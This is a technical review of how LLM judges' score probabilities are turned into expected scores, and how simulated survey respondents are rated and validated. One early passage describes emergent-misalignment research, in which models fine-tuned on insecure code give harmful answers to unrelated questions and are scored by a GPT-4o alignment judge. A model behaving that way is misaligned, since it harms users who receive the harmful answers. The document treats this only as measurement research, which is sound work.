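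Sometimes a judge assigns hardly any probability to the allowed scores. When the format of the judge's answer did not show where the score was, Wang and colleagues used the last position at which the allowed scores together had more than half of the probability. If there was no such position, they gave the response being rated a 1, the lowest score. A response can therefore get the lowest score just because the judge's answer was badly formatted. Dropping these items avoids that, but the dropped items may be unusual.

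### A 0–100 judge for misaligned answers

Alignment researchers use expected scores to study emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Each score is the average of the 101 possible ratings, weighted by the probability GPT-4o assigns to each. If it assigns 60 per cent to 30 and 40 per cent to 40, the score is 34.

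Researchers then count the answers that score below a threshold, so a small difference in score can change the count. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) counts an answer as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30, and *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) if it is below 50. If the rating model assigns an answer a 60 per cent probability of scoring 30 and a 40 per cent probability of scoring 20, the most probable score is 30, which is not below the threshold of 30, but the expected score is 26, which is.

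The average can also mislead when the goal is to count answers that score below a threshold, such as 30. If a judge gives a 75 per cent probability to a score of 20 and 25 per cent to a score of 80, the expected score is 35, which is above the threshold even though most of the probability is below it. Adding up the probabilities below the threshold would be more direct.

This judge can also reply CODE instead of a number if the answer is unrelated program code, or REFUSAL if the model declined to answer. The program in *Inoculation Prompting* therefore treats the result as a refusal or an error if the total probability on numbers is below 25 per cent. An answer with 70 per cent on REFUSAL and 30 per cent on numbers would still get a score, based on the 30 per cent.

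### Expected scores against modal scores

Liu, Iter and colleagues described the advantages of the average but did not compare it with the modal score. Wang and colleagues compared the two using GPT-4o and three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B) as judges. They tested the judges on RewardBench and MT-Bench, in which each item is a prompt with a better and a worse response. A judge got one point for preferring the better response and half a point for a tie.

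The expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. These cover every combination of the four judges, three ways of judging, prompts with and without written reasoning, and five sets of items (MT-Bench and the four parts of RewardBench). The comparisons overlap heavily, so they are much weaker evidence than 120 separate experiments. The table gives the accuracy on RewardBench when judges scored each response separately from 1 to 9.

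| Judge | Modal score, with reasoning | Expected score, with reasoning | Modal score, without | Expected score, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 87.4% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4% | 63.8% | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3% | 64.6% | 66.0% | 75.2% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from breaking ties. Without reasoning, GPT-4o gave both responses the same modal score on 17 per cent of pairs, and on 72 per cent of those pairs the better response had the higher expected score. Since a tie already counts as half correct, breaking these ties adds 0.17 × (72 − 50), or 3.7 percentage points, of the total gain of 4.0. Llama tied on 35 per cent of pairs, and its expected scores favoured the better response on 69 per cent of them, which accounts for 6.7 of its 7.1 points. On pairs without a tie, modal and expected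 scores were about equally accurate.

Lengthening the scale from 9 to 99 points did not have the same effect. The share of ties among GPT-4o's modal scores rose slightly, to 20 per cent, and the accuracy of those scores fell to 81.7 per cent. Rounding the expected score to a whole number on the 9-point scale removed most of the benefit of averaging, lowering GPT-4o's accuracy from 88.0 to 85.2 per cent and Llama's from 79.3 to 75.0 per cent.

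Wang and colleagues found a slightly better score than the plain average, which subtracts a penalty for the chance of a low rating:

penalty = √ E[max(μ − S, 0)²],

where S is a score drawn from the judge's probabilities and μ is their average. A response that is certain to get a 4 keeps its 4. A response with equal chances of a 3 and a 5 has the same average, but its penalty is 0.71, so it ends up with 3.29. This raised accuracy on RewardBench by 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 0.6 for Llama.

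These benchmarks test only whether the better response gets the higher score, so they do not show whether expected scores have a realistic spread.

### Why written reasoning narrows the probabilities

Many prompts ask the judge to explain its assessment before giving a score. In Wang and colleagues' tests, this made the judge's probability distribution over scores much narrower. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of an item's distribution on RewardBench fell from 0.103 without reasoning to 0.039 with it for GPT-4o, and from 0.101 to 0.060 for Llama. On the original nine-point scale, GPT-4o's standard deviation fell from about 0.8 points to 0.3.

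The narrowing happens because the judge bases its score on the particular explanation it has just written. If r stands for a possible explanation, the probability of a score over many runs is

P(k) = Σ P(r) P(k | r),

where the sum runs over all explanations the judge might write. A single run shows only P(k | r) for one of them. Suppose a judge is equally likely to write a favourable explanation that leads to an 8 and a critical one that leads to a 5. Its average over many runs is 6.5. But once it has written the favourable explanation, nearly all the probability is on the 8, and averaging over the score probabilities gives a number close to 8.

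*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports the same problem with judges that could label evidence as conflicting. The researchers examined the probabilities of the verdict token to find out whether a judge had considered this label before choosing another. The probabilities were uninformative because the judge had already reached a verdict in its written reasoning, and the token only repeated it. A probability of 99 per cent after an explanation is therefore poor evidence that the judge never considered another verdict.

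The narrowing matters most for developers who use expected scores. When judges scored RewardBench responses separately, leaving out the reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for expected scores but only 1.4 for modal scores. Across all tests in which judges gave scores, expected scores were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases.

Reasoning still helped when small judges had to name the better of two responses without scoring them. On MT-Bench, the accuracy of Prometheus's averaged verdicts fell from 75.4 to 33.4 per cent, worse than guessing, when it could not explain first. GPT-4o's modal scores on RewardBench were also about a point better with reasoning. Wang and colleagues tried only one prompt with short explanations in each setting, and their judges date from 2024 or earlier. For models that reason at length before answering, the gain in accuracy may outweigh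 the loss of spread.

### Crowded ratings, yes-probabilities and probes

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) studied 12 judges that rate one response at a time. For each of 5,000 prompts, the judges rated a response that GPT-4 had preferred and one it had rejected. They rated every response ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The most consistent judges gave their most frequent score in only 70 to 80 per cent of runs, and the least consistent in 40 to 50 per cent.

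The ratings clustered near the top of the 1-to-10 scale. Preferred responses often averaged above 8, but Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, a model trained specifically as a judge, also gave rejected responses averages of 7 to 8. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that most responses look good when a judge has nothing to compare them with.

Ties were correspondingly common. On a scale of 1 to 5, Llama 70B rated the preferred response higher in 50.1 per cent of pairs, tied in 42.5 per cent, and rated it lower in 7.4 per cent. On a scale of 1 to 10, it tied in 27.1 per cent and rated the preferred response lower in 11.7 per cent. Counting each tie as half right, its accuracy was 71 per cent on the 5-point scale and 75 per cent on the 10-point scale.

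On the longer scale, InternLM2.5 20B's ties fell from 69 to 34 per cent of pairs, but its accuracy, counting each tie as half correct, stayed at 51 per cent. The longer scale only replaced ties with guesses, so a drop in ties does not prove that a judge has told the responses apart.

Girrbach and colleagues tested three ways to get a finer score from the model. The first was the expected score. The second was to ask whether the response is good and record the probability of "yes". *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the usual formula for such a probability, which adds up the probabilities of all tokens that mean yes and divides by the total for yes and no. The third was a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes before it answers. The researchers trained the probes on pairs of better and worse responses.

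The table shows average accuracy on ten benchmarks of paired responses. The number from 1 to 10 is an ordinary direct rating, with ties broken at random.

| Judge | Number from 1 to 10 | Expected score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | not tested |
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | not tested |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
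| Prometheus 7B | 66% | 0% | 7% | 73% |

Girrbach and colleagues report a gain of up to 5 points, and the gain was between 4 and 6 points for the three judges that handled expected scores well. Prometheus did not follow the prompts that asked for only a number or a yes, so both methods failed completely with it.

Qwen's expected scores were worse than its direct ratings, which Girrbach and colleagues attribute to poorly calibrated probabilities. Another possible cause is that Qwen models split numbers into single digits. If the program counted the first digit of a 10 as a 1, the best responses would have received the lowest scores.

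Expected scores did not improve the correlation with ratings that people or GPT-4 had given to single responses. The average correlation was 0.59 for Phi-4 with either method, 0.60 against 0.61 for Llama and 0.64 against 0.63 for Selene. Breaking ties helps a developer choose between two responses, but it changes each score only slightly, so it has little effect on a correlation across the whole scale.

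The yes-probabilities did worse on this test, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.53 for the four judges that could use them. Most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1. The question has a single cut-off, so a judge may be almost certain that both a good and an excellent response pass it. Girrbach and colleagues argue that a developer can stretch and shift such scores without changing their order, which "effectively solves" the calibration problem. But the stretched scores would still be clustered at the two ends. A transformation such as ln(p / (1 − p)) separates 0.99 and 0.999 into 4.6 and 6.9, though only human ratings can show whether that difference is meaningful.

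Probes were useful for judges whose probabilities were unusable, but they too had a weaker correlation with single ratings, about 0.46 for Phi-4. Training them to separate better from worse responses probably pushed their scores towards the extremes. Their results also varied considerably between training runs.

When a judge puts nearly all its probability on one score, its expected score stays close to that score. But even small differences between expected scores can be informative. Girrbach and colleagues had judges score the responses of 22 models to each of 1,000 prompts and compared the resulting order with a ranking by GPT-5-mini. Llama's and Selene's expected scores varied little, but their rank correlations with that ranking were 0.45 and 0.48, up from 0.30 and 0.40 for direct ratings. Phi-4's expected scores varied much more but raised the correlation only from 0.38 to 0.42.

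### Combining several judges

A developer with several judges can combine their score probabilities before taking the average. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, did this with six open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. For each item, a small trained network gives every judge j a weight w(j), and the weights add up to one. The combined probability of score k is proportional to

exp[(1/T) Σ w(j) ln p(j, k)],

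where p(j, k) is the probability that judge j gives to score k, and T is 0.7. The final score is the average under the combined probabilities.

This formula favours scores on which the judges agree. Suppose one judge gives 50, 40 and 10 per cent to the scores 3, 4 and 5, another gives 10, 40 and 50 per cent, and both have the same weight. A plain average is 30, 40 and 30 per cent. The formula gives a narrower distribution of 23, 53 and 23 per cent. One judge can also nearly rule out a score by giving it a probability close to zero.

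The evaluation covered ten combinations of dataset and scale. JudgeMoE's average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.383, compared with 0.304 when all six judges had equal weight. The best single judge for each combination, picked with hindsight, averaged 0.341, and JudgeMoE's lead over it could be due to chance. With six more combinations added, JudgeMoE beat the best single judge by an average of 0.039 and did better in 12 of the 16. Some of these combinations use the same dataset with a different scale, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 16 independent combinations.

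Combining judges helps only a little because they make similar mistakes. The average correlation between the errors of two judges was 0.78. If m judges have equally large errors with a correlation of ρ, averaging their scores leaves a fraction

ρ + (1 − ρ)/m

of a single judge's error variance. With six judges this is 81 per cent, and even an unlimited number of them would leave 78 per cent.

The judges' full probabilities also added little to JudgeMoE beyond their modal and expected scores. A version that received only modal scores reached a correlation of 0.263, one that received only expected scores reached 0.310, and one that received both reached 0.367, close to the full method's 0.383. On translations rated from 1 to 10, COMET, a translation metric, reached 0.433 on its own, well above any combination of judges. Adding it to a group of three judges lowered JudgeMoE's correlation from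 0.247 to 0.162.

### Which models still show their probabilities

Access to token probabilities has become less reliable. According to Hsiao's September 2026 survey, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 return probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. GPT-5 returns none, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most five, and only under some settings. Five tokens cover a five-point scale only if all five are scores. Even 20 tokens leave out most of the scores on a scale of 0 to 100, though judges that favour multiples of five or ten probably put little probability on the missing ones.

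Whether OpenAI's newer models return token probabilities can depend on the settings. According to *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of OpenAI's interfaces, support for parameters can differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. A post in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes an error message that reasoning models do not support token probabilities. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer got them by turning reasoning off, but received an empty list after also asking for the answer in a fixed data format. Wang, Tan and colleagues could not restrict GPT-5.4's output to the five grades and read the grades' probabilities, so they scored it from its written answers.

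In July 2025, Google announced token probabilities for Gemini on its cloud platform (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). They worked with Gemini 2.5 but not with Gemini 3.0 Pro, released that November. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, and the reply was that this was intended for all 3.X models. Anthropic's Claude models have never returned token probabilities. Anthropic's guide to using Claude through OpenAI's software, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the field for them as always empty.

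These checks stop at GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, so a developer has to test any newer model. Open models are the safe choice, because anyone who runs one on their own hardware can read every logit. Hosted open models don't always provide probabilities. *LLMbench* (2026) found that the hosting companies Fireworks and Together return them for selected models, while many models available through the intermediary OpenRouter do not.

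### Sampling repeatedly or asking for percentages

Without token probabilities, a developer can ask for the same rating many times and average the answers. The average approaches the expected score as the number of samples grows, but slowly. For example, if an essay has probabilities of 5, 15, 35, 30 and 15 per cent for the scores 1 to 5, a single sampled score has a standard deviation of 1.06. The average of n samples then has a standard error of 1.06/√n, which is 0.34 for ten samples and still 0.11 for a hundred. Ten samples would also include no score of 1 in about 60 per cent of cases.

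Sampling does worst with confident judges. If a judge puts 99 per cent on one score, ten samples will all be the same about nine times out of ten, and the small differences that helped with Llama and Selene are lost. But a judge that reasons first writes a new explanation for each sample, so averaging the samples recovers some of the variation between explanations that a single run misses.

Another substitute is to ask the model to state a percentage for each possible answer. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses this method to predict how people in different countries answer survey questions. It cites a comparison by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2025), in which stated percentages did better than both token probabilities and a series of sampled answers written out by the model. Similarly, GPT-4o estimated survey results better when Jang and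 colleagues asked it for population shares.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compared the methods on choices of travel destination. When Llama-3.3-70B named one airport at a time, its answers concentrated on very few airports, at both low and high temperature. When it stated percentages, a single answer covered many airports. The comparison used the stated percentages as its reference, so it shows that they are more varied but not whether they are more accurate.

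All three studies were about how choices vary across a group of people. A judge that gives percentages for an essay instead has to express its uncertainty about one item. Being able to estimate accurately how opinions vary in a population does not guarantee that it can do this.

Hsiao studied a task closer to rating. Judges decided whether a statement about a text was true, for example that a summary was faithful to its source, and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. The basic prompt included an explanation of the confidence levels. An extended prompt added a statement that the judge had been overconfident in the past and an instruction to argue for both answers before deciding.

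The extended prompt made the stated confidence more varied and more accurate. Hsiao measures spread by how closely the scores match an even distribution over the range. For GPT-4.1, the spread rose from 53.5 to 86.9 per cent, roughly the difference between using three of ten equal intervals and using seven or eight. The calibration error, the typical gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, fell from 11.2 to 4.4 points. For GPT-5.4, the spread rose from 67.2 to 81.0 per cent and the calibration error fell from 12.7 to 9.1 points. The lower calibration error matters more than the wider spread, because accurate confidence scores may not be evenly distributed.

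Most of this came from the warning about overconfidence. When Hsiao added ordinary written reasoning to the warning, the spread fell again by about three points, but having the model argue for both answers preserved it. The full prompt lowered the accuracy of true-or-false verdicts by an average of 1.8 points in older models but raised it by 0.7 points in newer ones.

Hsiao also compared stated confidence with G-Eval on four OpenAI models that return token probabilities, checking both methods against expert ratings of summaries. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, stated confidence correlated steadily better with the expert ratings, while G-Eval's correlation went up and down. Hsiao concludes that stated confidence has become the better choice for OpenAI's leading models.

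The comparison does not isolate the effect of using token probabilities, because the prompts also differed. G-Eval's prompt asked for a rating on a scale, while the others asked for a verdict and a confidence level, and the extended one had the judge argue both sides first. Hsiao's case also rests partly on how little a judge's correlation with experts drops on qualities the experts disagree about. A judge can improve on that measure by correlating less with the experts on qualities they agree about.

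## Asking for words first and mapping them to the scale

Semantic similarity rating (SSR) works even with models that don't return token probabilities. The model answers a question in words, and a separate program compares the answer with one reference sentence for each scale point to produce probabilities over the scale. Maier and colleagues developed SSR for market research, where companies ask people how likely they are to buy a product that is still only an idea.

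### From a sentence to probabilities

The comparison uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings v and w is

γ = (v · w) / (|v| |w|),

which is the cosine of the angle between them and equals 1 when they point in the same direction.

Let t be the written answer and σ(r) the reference sentence for score r. On the purchase scale, the sentence for 1 expresses that a purchase is unlikely, the sentence for 3 expresses indifference, and the sentence for 5 expresses an intention to buy. If σ(ℓ) is the reference sentence least similar to the answer, the probability of score r is proportional to

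γ(σ(r), t) − γ(σ(ℓ), t) + ε δ(ℓ, r),

where δ(ℓ, r) is 1 if r = ℓ and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to one. The constant ε sets how much probability the least similar score receives. A further setting, T, changes the probabilities in the same way as a language model's temperature. Maier and colleagues kept ε at 0 and T at 1, so the least similar score gets no probability and the other four keep their shares.

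Suppose a simulated consumer writes that they would probably buy the product, and the answer has the similarities in this table.

| Score | Similarity to reference sentence | Minus the lowest | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.04 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 40% |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.06 | 30% |

The expected score is 3.9. The subtraction is necessary because sentences on the same topic have similar embeddings even when their meanings are opposite. Without it, all five probabilities would lie between 19 and 21 per cent.

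Maier and colleagues repeated the calculation with six sets of reference sentences and averaged the results. A score therefore gets a probability of zero only if its sentence is the least similar in all six sets.

### Fifty-seven product surveys

The test of SSR used 57 surveys of 9,300 Americans in total. In each survey, 150 to 400 people had rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy a proposed personal care product. For every participant, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash each received the slide describing the product and played a consumer with the same age, gender, income and other known details.

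The models answered in three ways. With direct rating, the model returned one digit. With follow-up rating, it wrote a short answer, and a second call to the same model converted that answer into a digit. SSR converted the same written answers with embeddings.

Maier and colleagues used KS similarity to compare the simulated and human rating distributions for each product. They also wanted to know whether simulated consumers preferred the same products as real ones, which they measured with correlation attainment. They split the participants in every survey into two random halves, 2,000 times over. Let R(xx) be the average correlation between the two halves' mean ratings across the 57 products, and R(xy) the average correlation between one half and an equally large sample of simulated consumers. Then

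correlation attainment = R(xy) / R(xx).

At 100 per cent, simulated consumers predict the ratings of one half as well as the other half does.

| Model and material | Direct: similarity | Direct: attainment | Follow-up: similarity | Follow-up: attainment | SSR: similarity | SSR: attainment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, slide | 0.26 | 82% | 0.72 | 85% | 0.88 | 90% |
| Gemini, slide | 0.39 | 80% | 0.59 | 92% | 0.80 | 91% |
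| GPT-4o, text only | 0.36 | 90% | 0.64 | 69% | 0.84 | 83% |
| Gemini, text only | 0.45 | 68% | 0.62 | 74% | 0.80 | 73% |

Under direct rating, the models mostly gave 3s, occasionally 2s or 4s, and almost never 1s or 5s. Most people gave 4s and 5s, which explains the low similarity. But the models gave their 2s and 4s to the right products often enough to reach an attainment of about 80 per cent. When Maier and colleagues changed the prompt to encourage high ratings, the distributions became somewhat more realistic, but the product ranking became worse.

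SSR produced the most realistic distributions in all four settings, but its advantage in ranking products was much less consistent. When the models saw a text description instead of the slide, GPT-4o's direct ratings ranked the products better than SSR did, even though their distribution was far from the human one. With Gemini, follow-up rating ranked products about as well as SSR did.

The attainment figures also make the results look closer to perfect than they are. GPT-4o's 90 per cent with SSR corresponds to a plain correlation of 0.72. Maier and colleagues treat R(xx) as the highest possible correlation, but a good simulator could exceed it, because both halves of a survey contain sampling noise and a simulator's ratings might contain very little. If the two halves have a correlation of 0.64, a program that gave every product's true average would have a correlation of √0.64, or 0.8,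 with either half, and therefore an attainment of 125 per cent.

Still, the models had clearly learned something about the products. Maier and colleagues trained an ordinary statistical classifier on half of the surveys, using the participants' demographic details and each product's category, price tier and source. It reached 65 per cent attainment on the other half, compared with 88 per cent for GPT-4o with SSR on the same test.

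Seven of the nine authors worked for PyMC Labs, a consulting firm, and the other two for Colgate-Palmolive, which sells personal care products. Both companies could benefit from a cheap replacement for consumer panels. The authors also adjusted the reference sentences by hand to suit these 57 surveys, so the results probably overstate how well SSR works. They acknowledge that they don't know how well the sentences would work elsewhere.

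Participants had also rated how relevant each product was to them, and Maier and colleagues wrote three new sets of reference sentences for this question. With Gemini, SSR again produced more realistic distributions than follow-up rating (a similarity of 0.81 against 0.62). But follow-up rating ranked the products better, with an attainment of 91 per cent against 82 per cent for SSR.

Follow-up rating raised GPT-4o's similarity from 0.26 to 0.72 without embeddings, so much of the improvement in spread came from asking for words at all. It still needed example answers for each score in the prompt to avoid the narrow distributions of direct rating. But asking models to reason explicitly moved their answers further from the human distribution in *Beyond Averages* (2026), which repeated a 2010 experiment on how Koreans bought instant noodles under 12 promotional offers. This held across model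 families and sizes. Written reasoning may settle the choice of number, which a short statement of opinion leaves open.

### A better match with less information

When Gemini was given the slide but no demographic details about the consumer, its SSR similarity rose from 0.80 to 0.91. Its correlation attainment fell from 92 to 50 per cent, using the best set of reference sentences in each case. The simulated ratings looked more like human ratings but contained much less information about which products people preferred.

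Averaged over all six sets, the attainment was only 15.5 per cent, while follow-up rating of the same written answers reached 64.3 per cent. The answers therefore contained product information that the embeddings did not capture. The gap was smaller with the text description and no demographic details, where SSR and follow-up rating both had attainments between 41 and 58 per cent.

High similarity was possible without this information because people liked all the products about equally. The average rating was 4.0, with a standard deviation between products of only 0.1 to 0.2 points. A program that returned the average human distribution for every product would probably score well on similarity but could not rank the products.

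Maier and colleagues suggest that a model without a detailed persona rates products more positively and makes too little use of the product description. With demographic details, SSR exaggerated the differences between products. GPT-4o's average ratings had a standard deviation of 0.31 across products, because it rated the weaker ones lower than people did. The researchers say this might help companies tell products apart, but it would mislead a company that took the size of the differences literally.

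### How much of the spread comes from the mapping

SSR can produce a wide rating distribution even when every simulated consumer gives the same answer. If they all wrote the sentence in the worked example, the distribution would be 0, 10, 20, 40 and 30 per cent, with an effective support of 3.6.

Some of this spread may reflect real ambiguity, because readers could disagree about whether "probably" means a 4 or a 5. Maier and colleagues give this as the reason for mapping an answer to a distribution. But the formula also spreads unambiguous answers. Suppose an answer exactly repeats the reference sentence for 5. Its similarity to that sentence is 1, and its similarities to the sentences for 1 to 4 might be 0.80, 0.82, 0.85 and 0.90. SSR would then put only 54 per cent of the probability on 5 and give an expected score of 4.3.

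The width also depends on settings that have nothing to do with the answer. Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, stretches the similarities to run from 0 to 1 and then applies a softmax with a temperature of 0.15:

p(r) ∝ exp(s(r) / 0.15),

where s(r) is the stretched similarity. Applied to the worked example, this gives the 4 a probability of 81 per cent instead of 40 and lowers the effective support from 3.6 to 1.8. Both versions use the same answer, the same reference sentences and the same embeddings. Only a comparison with human ratings can show which width is right.

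Vera Pichardo tested this version on 69 survey answers written by a person, each with an intended rating from 1 to 5. The answers covered eight subjects, such as satisfaction, trust and value for money. SSR's expected score, rounded to a whole number, matched the intended rating on 67 per cent of the answers with one embedding model and 77 per cent with another. When Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o rated the same answers directly, they matched 87 per cent and 83 per cent of the intended ratings, and neither was ever more than one point off.

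The language models' prompts included the survey question, and SSR's calculation did not. This apparent advantage does not explain the gap, because removing the question made the models slightly more accurate.

SSR's accuracy depended heavily on its reference sentences. In a pilot test with 17 answers, replacing formal sentences such as "I am very dissatisfied" with more natural descriptions of experiences raised the share of exact matches from 53 to 82 per cent. The formal sentences were too similar for the embeddings to separate them. Adding the survey question to every reference sentence also made them too similar and lowered the share to 65 per cent. On the larger test, SSR matched 90 per cent of the answers about satisfaction but only 33 per cent of those about importance. Each of these subjects had ten answers or fewer.

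### Larger errors as a measure of uncertainty

The main experiment tested whether a model rates its own writing differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 345 survey answers in five styles, each aimed at a particular rating. Claude, GPT-4o and SSR then rated them. In the table, an error is the rating minus the intended rating. The last column adds the square of the average error to the error variance.

| Rater | Exact match | Average error | Error variance | Average squared error |
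|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | −0.23 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o | 75% | −0.15 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| SSR | 50% | +0.08 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

GPT-4o's errors varied about as little as Claude's, so the narrow spread does not come from a model rating its own text. Vera Pichardo concludes that language models produce "artificially precise" ratings that understate uncertainty, and that SSR's fourfold variance reflects real uncertainty in the measurement.

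The numbers do not support this conclusion, because the fourfold difference is in the variance of the errors, not of the ratings. A smaller error variance means that a rater missed the intended rating by more consistent amounts and, if the average error is also small, that the rater was more accurate. Adding −1, 0 or +1 at random to each of Claude's ratings would raise its error variance from 0.21 to about 0.88, ignoring the ends of the scale. That would almost match SSR's, but the added variation would contain no information about how uncertain any answer was.

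A method represents uncertainty well if it is right more often when it is more confident. SSR partly passes this test, because on the human-written answers it matched exactly more often when its probabilities were more concentrated. But its average confidence rose from 0.50 on human-written answers to 0.57 on Claude's, while its share of exact matches fell from about two thirds to a half. Confidence here is calculated from the entropy of the probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. A single digit from Claude comes with no measure of confidence, so its precision can mislead only if the user assumes that the digit is certain.

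Two results do favour SSR. Its average error was close to zero, which helps when a researcher needs only the mean of many answers, although the researcher could also correct Claude's bias with a small set of human ratings. SSR also matched more of Claude's answers about purchase intent than Claude did, 70 per cent against 57. Purchase intent is the subject of Maier and colleagues' study, but the comparison used only 40 texts.

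A second method is also useful because agreement between two language models is weak evidence that both are right. Claude and GPT-4o gave the same rating to 86 per cent of the texts, more often than either matched the intended rating. They must therefore have agreed on a rating other than the intended one for at least 12 per cent of the texts. Vera Pichardo suggests using the language model's rating and having a person check any answer for which the SSR rating differs from it by more than a point.

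The intended ratings are uncertain. One person assigned them for the 69 human-written answers and judged that another reader might reasonably choose differently for about 14. Ratings from several people would show whether SSR's errors fall mainly on texts people disagree about. If they do, that would support Vera Pichardo's interpretation far better than the error variance does.

### Realistic answers and valid respondents

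Simulated respondents may be a poor match for the people they are meant to represent, even when the distribution of answers to every question is realistic. Several audits in 2026 compared them. The two largest used fixed answer options instead of SSR, so they test the simulation but not the mapping from words to the scale.

*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) used data from 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. The study gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini 31 facts about each participant, including age, income and personal values. The models then answered 15 questions that the participant had also answered, on subjects such as trust, immigration and climate change.

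The table splits the variance of the answers into the part a regression could predict from the 31 facts and the part it could not. All values are fractions of the total human variance.

| Source | Total variance | Predicted by the profile | Not predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.15 |

Gemini's answers had almost as much variance as people's, but most of it came from differences between profiles. People with the same profile vary a great deal, but the models gave answers close to what is typical for the profile. Asking GPT-5-mini the same question again did not restore this variation. The variance across its repeated answers was only 12 per cent of the human variance that the profile could not predict.

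Gemini's simulated answers had a correlation of 0.28 with the matched person's answers, and GPT-5-mini's had a correlation of 0.26. Both are well below the correlation of about 0.44 (√0.19) between the regression's predictions and individual answers. That is a fairer benchmark than 1, because the profile predicts only 19 per cent of the human variance.

SSR would probably add variation within each profile, because it spreads every answer over several scores. This could make the distribution for one question look right, but it would not reproduce the reasons two people with the same profile hold different opinions, or how a person's answers to different questions relate to each other.

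Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) audited those relationships in *Plausible but Not Valid*. They gave 37 text-writing models the same profiles of Lithuanian employees that they used in their audit of direct-decision models. The models' answers varied less across the questionnaire than people's did, with an average standard deviation per respondent of 0.79 points, compared with 1.19 for people. A combined score measured how well each model reproduced the distributions, correlations and group differences in the human data. The best model scored 0.81, and the real answers of the same 100 employees scored 0.89.

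A statistical baseline without a language model scored 0.82. It used answers from 163 other employees to estimate how often people gave each answer and how answers to different questions were related, then generated new answers with the same patterns. The comparison somewhat favors the baseline, because it had access to real answers from the same survey. Still, the result shows that a method can generate realistic-looking answers without any understanding of the people surveyed.

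Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted a regression to each model's simulated answers to predict work performance from attitudes and engagement, then tested it on real employees. A regression fitted to human answers explained 28 per cent of the variance. Those fitted to simulated answers did worse on average than predicting the same value for everyone, with a mean R² of −0.14. Four models matched the human result, but the model with the best combined score had an R² of −0.24.

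The simulated data also contained effects that the human data did not. Seven indirect effects, in which one variable influences another through a third, were not statistically significant among people, but four of them were significant in the models' pooled answers. A researcher could therefore draw explanations from such data that are not true of real employees.

Simulated respondents can also be used to predict which survey questions will divide people. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports a preregistered test in which the model's predicted variance for 12 questions on a 1-to-5 scale had a rank correlation of only 0.03 with the observed variance. In a second check, the researchers divided the variance by the maximum possible for the mean answer, and the correlation was 0.66 across 21 questions. If the scale is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and the mean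 is m, that maximum is m(1 − m), so a mean near either end leaves little room for disagreement.

The model's predictions therefore contained some information about how divided people would be at a given average, but they could not identify the more divisive questions among those with the same format. The previous year's responses ranked the questions by variance better than the model did (a correlation of 0.43 against 0.31). The model also predicted that 4 per cent of residents would know nothing about a neighbourhood called Homeland, but 56 per cent did not know it.

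Good overall results can hide large errors for particular groups. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, give several examples, including a 2023 study of American voters by Argyle and colleagues. Simulated and real answers in that study correlated at 0.90 or higher overall but at only about 0.02 for political independents in 2020. Maier and colleagues advise caution with subgroups because their simulated consumers reproduced the effects of age and income fairly well but did not consistently reproduce those of gender, region and ethnicity.

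Tigre and Souto separate two causes of error. A panel may contain the wrong mix of people, or the model may give the wrong answers for people of a given kind. Suppose half of a company's customers are young and give an average rating of 4, while the older half give an average of 3, so the true mean is 3.5. If 80 per cent of the simulated panel is young, and the model gives young people an average of 4.5 but gets older people right, the simulated mean is 4.2. Reweighting the panel to the right mix of ages lowers it to 3.75. The remaining error comes from the model's answers for young people, and correcting it requires ratings from real customers.

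### Simulating a population and rating an item

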